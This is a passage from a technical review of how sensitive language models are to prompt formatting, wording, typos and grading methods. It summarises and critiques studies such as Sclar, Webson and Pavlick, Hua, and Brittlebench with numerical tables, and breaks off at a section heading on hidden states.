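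OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" between examples to 33.0% with "?". Its mean over the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Few people would separate examples with a question mark. The usual choice, a line break, was the best separator for Llama-3.1-8B. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the spreads for the four open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

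Su and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a line that described the examples as multiple-choice questions and named the character separating them. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Some of the gain may come from describing the task rather than naming the character.

Invisible characters at the end of a prompt can matter as much. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) added spaces, tabs or line breaks after programming problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model solved between 0% and 34% of them, depending on the ending, and two of the eight added endings reduced its score almost to zero. The paper attributes this to the tokenizer. In code, a line break and the indentation after it often form one token, so a prompt that already ends in a line break can force the model to continue from a token sequence that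 was rare in its training data.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

A larger change is to put the whole prompt in another document format. Markdown marks headings and lists with symbols such as "#", while JSON and YAML store text as named fields. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, wrote the same prompts in these three formats and in plain text, and tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results below, in percent, are for one version of GPT-3.5 and both versions of GPT-4:

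| Model | MMLU, best | MMLU, worst | HumanEval, best | HumanEval, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.7 (JSON) | 50.0 (Markdown) | 59.8 (JSON) | 40.2 (plain) |
| GPT-4 32k | 81.3 (Markdown) | 77.8 (JSON) | 76.2 (plain) | 22.0 (JSON) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2 (Markdown) | 73.9 (JSON) | 86.6 (Markdown) | 82.9 (plain) |

JSON was the best prompt format for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and the worst for GPT-4. He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust to changes in format. Their HumanEval results support this for GPT-4 Turbo but not for GPT-4 32k, which has a 54-point gap between its best and worst formats, the largest in their results. A gap that large may reflect the form of the model's output more than its ability to program.

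They also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to the Markdown and JSON versions of only 16% of the MMLU questions. But with accuracies of 50% and 60%, even two unrelated sets of answers would both be right on about 30% of the questions. The comparison probably counted differences in wording, so the 16% figure is weak evidence of how often the chosen option changed.

The best format also varies among newer models. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025) searched for the best styling for questions about tables. DeepSeek V3 did best with a Markdown prompt and the table in HTML, and Phi-3 Medium with a JSON prompt and the table as comma-separated values. Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *Questionnaire meets LLM* (2025), plain text was competitive with HTML, JSON and XML on survey data for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports only slight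 gains from putting HumanEval problems into structured formats.

The effect may depend on how demanding the prompt is. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) had five models look up facts in a long invented encyclopedia, written as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered nearly all questions correctly in every format. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right with plain text and 82% to 87% with the other formats. The plain version was the shortest, so length cannot explain the gap. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, getting 87% right, compared with 67% for Markdown. Three quarters of its errors with Markdown were refusals that cited too little information.

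Each of these percentages comes from 20 questions asked three times. Haiku's gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of questions, but Sonnet's 20-point gap amounts to about four questions, so it is weaker evidence.

### Remedies

Researchers had proposed several methods for reducing format sensitivity, but had mostly tested them separately. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared them on 52 of the 53 tasks used by Sclar and colleagues, dropping one for labeling errors. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using ten formats per task. They counted a method as successful on a model if it significantly reduced the average spread.

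Batch calibration did best. Like contextual calibration, it estimates how far a prompt pushes the model towards each label, but it uses a batch of real questions instead of an input like "N/A". It averages each label's log-probability over the batch, then subtracts that average from the label's score on every question. Suppose the averages are −0.4 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no", and one question scores −0.6 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no". The corrected scores are −0.2 and 0.4, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The method reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them.

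However, batch calibration, like the GlobalE score, assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct for 90% of the questions, batch calibration's standing relative to the other methods fell the most.

Averaging the probabilities from five formats reduced the spread on four models but also lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. Fine-tuning the models on varied formats raised accuracy greatly, as expected from extra training on labeled examples, but it reduced the spread on only one model and increased it on another. Su and colleagues fine-tuned on varied separators and also failed to remove their effect. Brief training on many formats does not seem to make a model insensitive to format.

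The scoring method again made a large difference. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with likelihood scoring and 16 when the model wrote an answer that had to match the correct one exactly. All eight models were less stable when they wrote their answers, which is closer to how people use them.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which they treated as frontier models, though both have since been replaced by newer ones. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt for the two large models included an instruction in capitals to output only the answer, which may have prevented some wrongly formatted answers. Even so, their spread reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

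Because batch calibration needs the model's probabilities, Seleznyov and colleagues instead used a majority vote over several formats for the two large models. One bad format is less likely to spoil a vote than an average. Voting reduced the spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 with almost no change in accuracy, but it requires running the model several times per question.

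## The wording of instructions, including misleading and irrelevant ones

Unlike separators, the words of an instruction carry meaning. A good model should give the same answers when only the phrasing changes, and different answers when the instruction asks for something else. Most experiments on wording test only the first requirement. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models respond to a change in meaning by giving them misleading or irrelevant instructions.

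### Five kinds of template

In their main task, the model reads a sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from it. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Moderately misleading | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
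| Extremely misleading | {premise} Is this a sports news? {hypothesis} |
| Irrelevant | {premise} If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "{hypothesis}"? |
| Empty | {premise} {hypothesis} |

Under every template, the correct answer was "yes" if the hypothesis followed and "no" if it didn't. A model that carried out the instruction in a misleading template would therefore score badly.

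They tested ALBERT (a small masked model), several sizes of T5, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and T0, a version of T5 fine-tuned on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, none of them about entailment. With solved examples to learn from, no model did noticeably better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. The misleading templates gave mixed results. T0 did about as well with the moderately misleading templates as with the instructive ones but worse with the extreme ones, while the reverse was true for ALBERT. Nearly every model did much worse with empty templates.

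The solved examples weaken this result. GPT-3 received them in its prompt, but Webson and Pavlick trained the other models on them, and a model trained on 32 labeled pairs can learn the task from the labels, whatever the template's wording. Testing without examples avoids this problem, but only the T0 models scored well above chance that way.

The largest version, T0++, did significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other kinds. But it scored 78% with "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% with a remark about Middle English inflections in place of an instruction.

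Webson and Pavlick considered whether the models ignore the template, but that can't fully explain the results, because empty templates don't do as well as the others. Perhaps two sentences with something like a question between them are enough to suggest the task. A person might guess it from the same clues, but Webson and Pavlick assumed, without an experiment, how people would compare with the models.

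### Too little and too much sensitivity

Scoring equally well with a right and a wrong instruction is a different failure from scoring differently with two paraphrases. In the first case, the model responds too little to meaning, and in the second it responds too much to form. Three invented models show the difference on the entailment task:

| Model | Clear instruction | Paraphrase of it | "Is that grammatically correct?" |
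|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| Too little sensitivity to meaning | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Too much sensitivity to form | 80% | 60% | 53% |

A study that used only paraphrases would find no spread in performance for the first two models and call both robust. It would also need an instruction with a different meaning to tell them apart. Webson and Pavlick raise this concern about T0. They call it somewhat "too robust" because, when T0 and T5 models of the same size were both given solved examples, T0 distinguished proper instructions from bad ones less well.

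A model can be too sensitive to the choice of answer words and not sensitive enough to the meaning of the instruction. When Webson and Pavlick kept the template and changed the answer words, ALBERT and T0 learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the pairs mean nearly the same thing. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's performance by 22.2 points after 32 examples, which is reasonable because the swap reverses their meaning. But an irrelevant template with "yes" and "no" often outperformed a clear instruction with "cat" and "dog" as the answers.

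Fine-tuning on instructions did not remove the sensitivity to wording. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that the accuracy of instruction-tuned models still varied by more than five points between wordings, even on tasks they had seen in training. The paper also questions the common advice to write prompts in simple, frequent words.

### The worst of eleven phrasings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested how rewording a request affects a model's answers in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They took everyday requests from an existing benchmark, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one ten times, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own answer. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18% over all versions, 54.86% with the best version of each request and 9.38% with the worst.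 The 45.48-point gap between best and worst is often quoted as a measure of excessive sensitivity to wording.

The best and worst versions differed from request to request, as in the experiments on option order, so no general style of phrasing would move the score by 45 points. The gap between best and worst also grows with the number of versions, from 16.33 points with two to 33.60 with five and 45.48 with eleven. The figure for two is the easiest to interpret because it is the average difference between two randomly chosen phrasings of a request. Some of that difference is probably noise from sampling and the judge.

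Some of the differences are clearly contradictions. When asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam, Llama-2-7B-chat answered yes to one wording and no to another, with scores of 0.9922 and 0.0005.

Cao and colleagues also asked whether the same phrasings are bad for every model. They measured agreement between the models' rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and described the agreement as moderate within the Llama family (0.443) and much lower across all seven models (0.238). However, W depends on the number of models k, and unrelated rankings give an average of 1/k. The average rank correlation between pairs of models is

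$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{kW - 1}{k - 1}$$

which comes to 0.16 for the three Llama models and 0.11 for all seven. For the two Gemma models, W is 0.548 and the correlation only 0.10. Even a closely related model is therefore a poor guide to which phrasing to avoid.

The models could not reliably pick out good phrasings themselves. When shown the best and worst versions of a request, Llama-2-70B-chat chose the better one 58.92% of the time, and the other three models tested were close to 50%. When it rewrote the requests in its preferred wording, its average score fell to 15.65%. Averaging its next-token probabilities over all eleven versions gave 31.36%, whichever version the user typed, but took several times as much computation. These are older models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

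### Searching for irrelevant prompts that work

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for unrelated text that raises a newer model's score. Their search, unlike AutoPrompt's, produces readable English and needs only the model's answers.

The model Qwen3.5-27B writes 24 system prompts and is told not to mention the task or give advice on solving it. A filter rejects prompts that contain forbidden words, which for math problems include "number" and "calculate". The search tests the remaining prompts on labeled questions, has the same model write 24 variations on the best five, and repeats this for three rounds. It then uses separate validation questions to pick the final prompt.

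The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over seven benchmarks of math, science, medicine and reasoning. The general prompts are seven standard ones, such as a request to think step by step. PromptWizard automatically optimizes a prompt for each benchmark.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
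| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

Only the largest model did clearly better with spurious prompts than with both alternatives. Each spurious prompt was also the best of up to 96 candidates, while the general prompts were not chosen through a search.

Qwen3.5-27B scored suspiciously low with the general prompts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it got between 47% and 83%, while the much smaller OLMo-3-7B reached about 89% with either kind of optimized prompt. Perhaps the general prompts led to long answers that were cut off or never stated a result clearly, whereas the spurious prompts usually require a short answer with a fixed final line. Counting the unreadable answers under each prompt would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding them.

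An experiment with gibberish fits this explanation. Batorski and colleagues replaced most of the text with strings like "q9&1!x", leaving a few English phrases such as "No extra text" and the instruction for the final line. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with a readable spurious prompt and 41.1% with the best general prompt. But format isn't always enough, since the smallest model scored close to chance on murder mysteries when the prompt contained only the format instruction.

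Many of the prompts are also more relevant than the name suggests. The one for Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA describes four tiles, of which "only one fits the empty slot", much like the options in a multiple-choice question. For a similar prompt about catalog cards, the paper explains that the cards stand for the answer options. Batorski and colleagues found that the prompts were about as dissimilar from descriptions of the tasks as random text was, but they compared embeddings, a comparison that can easily miss a metaphor. A better example of irrelevant text is a prompt about a scribe copying a forbidden book by candlelight. Qwen3.5-27B scored 46% on competition math with this prompt, compared with 34% with the best general prompt.

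Metaphor matters even more in the steering experiments. One prompt about breathing in a cave includes the hint that among the options "the first one is the only presence felt". It made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for the plain order "Always pick the first answer" and 56.7% for gibberish. The model seems to have responded to the hint's meaning.

The evidence for other kinds of steering is mixed:

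- **Wrong answers.** On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B chose a wrong option 72.2% of the time, about what random guessing among four options would give. On an easier science test, where it normally gets about 96% right, it chose wrong options 81% of the time, which is a large effect.
- **Prime numbers.** With spurious prompts, all four models gave prime answers to between 14% and 16% of math problems. Such similar figures suggest that about 15% of the answers would have been prime anyway. The direct order raised Qwen3.5-27B to 65.7%.

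The prompts generally transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks. OLMo-3-7B scored only 14.2% on GSM8K with a prompt optimized for it on medical questions, perhaps because the prompt asked for an option letter when the answer was a number. But Qwen3.5-27B did as well with a single prompt optimized for all seven benchmarks (73.3%) as with a separate prompt for each (73.2%). The study tested no model above 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may respond differently.

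### 132,000 rewordings

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for a general pattern. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions, for tasks such as coding, math and creative writing, ten times. Two versions were paraphrases, two added unrelated background, two changed the style, two made the request vaguer and two added typing errors. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

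For each instruction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its eleven scores, and then fitted a line through all 12,000 points:

$$\text{mean} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

Instructions with higher average performance also tend to be more stable, a relationship Xie and colleagues call a scaling law. An instruction with a standard deviation of 5 points would have an expected mean of 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 points would have an expected mean of 72.

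The standard deviation measures more than sensitivity to wording. Making a request vaguer changes its meaning, and the judge compared every answer with the original instruction, so an answer that suited the vaguer version could lose points. Each version got only one answer, so the figure also includes sampling noise. The judge saw all eleven answers together and was told to use the whole scale and give different scores for even subtle differences, which probably increased the spread.

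### Scores near the ceiling

Part of the relationship probably follows from the scale. If an instruction usually scores about 90 points, a version of it can score much lower but hardly any higher. Suppose all eleven answers to one instruction score 90, while eight answers to another score 90 and three score 40. The first instruction has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 0, and the second has a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 22. The three low scores both lower the mean and raise the standard deviation.

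The relationship between an instruction's mean score and its standard deviation may also depend on a minority of instructions. Xie and colleagues split the instructions at the median of each measure and counted 3,247 with high and stable scores. That group would contain about 3,000 instructions if the two measures were unrelated, and about 4,900 if they were as strongly correlated as the reported R² implies and the data were roughly bell-shaped. A few instructions with very uneven scores probably determine the fitted line, while most show little connection between the two measures.

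The same arithmetic affects an earlier result from *ProSA*, in which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight open models twelve prompts per question and averaged the disagreement over all pairs of prompts. On the easier benchmarks, more accurate models were less sensitive. But a model that is right 90% of the time can average at most about 0.20 disagreement, while one that is right 60% of the time can reach 0.52. Zhuo and colleagues also found that models were less sensitive when they were more confident in the correct answer, which gives a reason for the pattern besides this limit.

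Results further from the ceiling are less regular. *SCORE* (2025) tested nine models with ten prompts each on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best model, Llama-3.1 405B, averaged 72.8% and had the narrowest range, 4.4 points. Among the other models, there was no clear relationship between average accuracy and range. Mistral Large averaged 63.6% with a range of 18.6 points, and Qwen-2 7B averaged 41.3% with a range of 10.2.

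Xie and colleagues also tried to make instructions more stable, which is a more direct test than a correlation between different tasks. They had noticed technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", in the instructions with high and stable scores. An automatic rewriter then added such wording to 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task. The judge's scores changed as follows:

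| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

In the last two rows, the scores became more stable while the mean fell. This is an exception to the proposed law, and the ceiling can't explain it. The more likely cause is that the rewriter narrowed the request, since answers to a narrower request resemble one another more. In one example, it turned a request for a function that sorts a list into a request for QuickSort, a particular sorting algorithm the user had not asked for.

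## How much sensitivity remains when answers are graded by meaning

Part of the sensitivity in the experiments so far comes from the grading method. When Sclar and colleagues required an exact match, many answers were marked wrong only because they were in an unexpected form. In September 2025, Hua and colleagues argued that most of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from grading methods that miss correct answers, and that models look much more stable when answers are graded by meaning.

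### Twelve templates and two ways of grading

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks. ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond are multiple choice, while NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions) need written answers.

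GPT-4o produced 12 templates for each benchmark by paraphrasing. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels (letters or numbers) and how the model should state its choice. All models ran at temperature zero.

Conventional grading scored multiple-choice answers by likelihood, which worked only for the open models. It scored NarrativeQA answers by word overlap, so "Fifty years" gets half credit if the correct answer is "50 years". For model grading, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched.

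On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. Under model grading, the deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Model grading |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
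| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Adding the three commercial models raises the model-graded figures to between 0.90 and 0.95, probably because those models score higher than the small ones under any template. Among the four open models, the ranking on GPQA Diamond still depends a good deal on the template.

Likelihood scoring may have done so badly because of the reply format that some templates require. One instructs the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. The most probable next token is then "I", and the probabilities of the bare letters may reveal little about which option the model would pick. Gemma's lowest score, 25%, is what guessing among four options would give.

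Likelihood scoring is not always this unstable. For the same Gemma model, Seleznyov and colleagues had found much less variation with likelihood scoring than with exact matching. Their prompts ended in an empty answer field, where a bare answer is the natural continuation. The film-review prompts from 2021 also ended this way, so the objection does not account for the order effects there.

A good grader doesn't have to be a language model. On MATH, the conventional method simplifies both answers and checks whether they are mathematically equal. It gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as model grading.

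The improvement also appears in older models. For Llama-2-7B-chat, model grading cut the deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the problem had always come from the grading, so newer models did not fix it.

Model graders can also introduce variation. As graders, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge for six of the seven models. But when Gemini graded its own answers, the deviation across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o mini graded them.

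### Flips behind stable averages

To check the model grader, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, from one model under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the grader's. They also show how often the choice of template changed whether an answer was right:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
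|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |

Hua and colleagues take the combined figure of 73% as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, but the other 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%. Average accuracy stayed stable because flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

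The 48% counts disagreements among any of the 12 templates, so it overstates the difference between two of them. A pairwise figure follows from Fleiss' kappa, the agreement statistic in the same results:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average share of questions on which two templates disagree, and $D_{\text{expected}}$ is the share on which they would disagree if right and wrong verdicts were distributed at random. For right-or-wrong verdicts, $D_{\text{expected}}$ is at most 0.5, so with a kappa of 0.67 on GPQA Diamond, two templates disagree on at most 0.33 × 0.5, or about 16%, of the questions. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma gets about 90% right, a kappa of 0.77 means that two templates disagree on about 4% of the questions.

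These estimates come from only 50 questions per benchmark, and not all the flips are due to wording. The MATH templates differ in their demonstrations as well as their wording. On NarrativeQA the students often disagreed with each other, so some flips may come from inconsistent grading. The SimpleQA templates, however, are an easy test because they only add an opening line such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question."

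### Correct answers that a program can't read

The model grader in this study scores only the final answer, not whether the tested model followed the template's format instruction. If a template requires "Answer: B" and the model writes a paragraph concluding that the answer is B, it gets full credit. This is reasonable for measuring the model's knowledge. But many applications pass the output to another program, which may reject that paragraph, and the grader's scores don't reflect such failures.

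Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measures accuracy and readability separately. He put questions from seven benchmarks into five formats: a plain request, a JSON object, labeled fields, labeled fields between begin and end markers, and reasoning followed by a final answer. He ran 200 questions per benchmark five times in each format, for a total of 140,000 outputs from four models. The index is the best accuracy minus the worst across formats. A companion index does the same for the share of outputs from which a parser could extract an answer. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, in percentage points:

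| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4's result comes largely from its use of Markdown code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. The JSON prompt ruled out Markdown, but 85.3% of the model's replies began with a fence. The parser could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Removing the fence before parsing would probably have made many of these answers readable. The model's accuracy range is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge, although the model did fail to follow a clear instruction.

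Mehta also fitted a regression in which a ten-point drop in readable outputs goes with an 8.2-point drop in accuracy, after controlling for model, task and format. Part of this is automatic, because he counted every unreadable output as wrong. If 80% of a model's readable answers are right, making another 10% of its outputs unreadable lowers accuracy by eight points even if the format has no other effect. Comparing accuracy among only the readable outputs would better test whether format also affects the answers themselves.

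Another weakness is that he limited every output to 24 tokens. A model that reasons first, as one format requires, can easily run out of tokens before it answers, so the limit rather than the format may have caused some of the unreadable outputs. Qwen2.5-72B's small range could be noise, because chance alone would produce a range of about that size if any two formats disagreed on just 5% of 200 questions.

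### Fifteen edits to six benchmarks

Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models on *Brittlebench*, which applies 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and told both to output only the letter of the answer. With the original questions, Claude scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. The table shows how many points they lost with some of the edits:

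| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Common words such as "of" deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Paraphrases (average of three kinds) | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Claude lost an average of 1.5 points across all the edits, and GPT-5 lost 4.0. Claude lost 0.1 points on paraphrases, which supports the claim that the average scores of good models hardly depend on wording.

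By default, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typing error, so this was not a small edit. Even so, when GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest edits, it flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer.

Merged words, spaces around punctuation, a persona and paraphrases each lowered GPT-5's score by about four or five points, which is oddly uniform for edits with so little in common. Padding the question with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks barely lowered it. Some unnoticed difference between the runs may have contributed to this pattern.

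Verdicts on individual questions again flip more often than the small average losses suggest. Romanou and colleagues attribute over a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' scores to the edits. For a model with 77% accuracy, the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18, and a quarter of that is about 0.044. Two randomly chosen versions of a question would then produce different verdicts about twice that often, or 9% of the time. The 9% includes any sampling noise.

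For the open models, comparing the two versions of the paper partly tests the objection about grading. The March 2026 version scored answers by likelihood. For a revised version, the researchers had the models write an answer, after any reasoning they chose to do, and put the final letter inside a tag. The table compares the average number of points lost when prompts contained no demonstrations. Word edits include typing errors and split words, and padding means quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends.

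| Model | Word edits, likelihood | Word edits, written | Padding, likelihood | Padding, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

In the revised version, losses from word edits grew for all six models, while losses from padding grew for three and shrank for the other three. If likelihood scoring had caused most of the sensitivity, the losses should have shrunk.

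However, grading that requires a tag is also a form of rigid matching. With demonstrations in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, far below chance, so many of its outputs probably had no readable tag. Grading the same outputs by meaning would show how much of the drop in score is due to wrong answers.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but even a swap between two neighboring models counts as a change, and it lowers the rank correlation only to 0.94. In prompts without demonstrations, the correlation with the original ranking was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most edits, but lower for quotation marks (0.67) and line breaks (0.63).

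Grading by meaning has limits in programming. On HumanEval, word edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied errors from the edited prompts into their code, writing variable names such as "numbe r". Code with such names doesn't run, even if a lenient grader might see that its logic is correct.

### Typing errors and reasoning

Damaged spelling causes some of the largest remaining losses in stronger models, and reasoning does not reliably reduce them. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step on questions with typing errors, deleted words or extra spaces. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the loss from the edits fell only about 15%, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In the main results, the same three edits lowered Claude's score by 5.1 points on average, so the reasoning test probably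 used a different setup.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found larger losses in a newer model, GPT-5.4. They changed one character in each of 10% of the words, either by replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. They ran the model with reasoning switched off and at high reasoning effort. Its accuracy on clean questions was about 91% in both settings. The table shows the loss in points on four benchmarks:

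| Benchmark | Wrong keys, no reasoning | Wrong keys, high effort | Swapped letters, no reasoning | Swapped letters, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the accuracy loss, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through more steps. The evidence is weak. Each figure comes from 100 questions, reasoning helped on PIQA, and HellaSwag accounts for most of the difference with wrong keys. Across all 400 questions with wrong keys, accuracy was 5.7 points lower with reasoning, only about twice the standard error if the two samples are treated as independent. A safer conclusion is that reasoning did not remove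 the loss. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

A larger loss with reasoning can also be misleading when reasoning raises the score on unedited prompts. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 42% when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned step by step. With swapped letters, it scored 40% answering directly and 70% with reasoning. The loss grew from 2 points to 20, but the model still scored 30 points higher with reasoning on the edited prompts.

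Reasoning had worked much better against reordered statements. Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-5.4 answered almost consistently at high reasoning effort. One likely reason is that a typing error can destroy information, while reordering keeps all of it, so a model can put the statements back in order.

Swapping two characters in a math problem can change the correct answer, for example by turning 15 into 51. A model that then solves the problem with 51 has made no mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that four smaller open models got 77% of previously solved GSM8K questions wrong when a swap changed a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Some of the losses on GSM8K, including GPT-5.4's, may therefore come from questions whose correct answer had changed.

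The 33% shows that changed numbers are not the whole explanation. To test what else matters, they took math problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in the part needed for the solution. The open models' accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the irrelevant sentence was changed, a drop small enough to be chance, and by 21.0 points when the needed part was changed. Adding filler words such as "um" also had almost no effect. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 84.5% on the original GSM8K problems, 84.0% with filler words and 56.9% with swapped letters.

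## What a rewording changes inside the model, and training against it

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called a hidden state, and updates these vectors layer by layer until it predicts the next token. Two wordings of a prompt produce different hidden states even when they lead to the same answer. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu measured how far apart the hidden states of equivalent prompts are and argued that this distance explains why the outputs differ.

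### A bound on the change in log-probability

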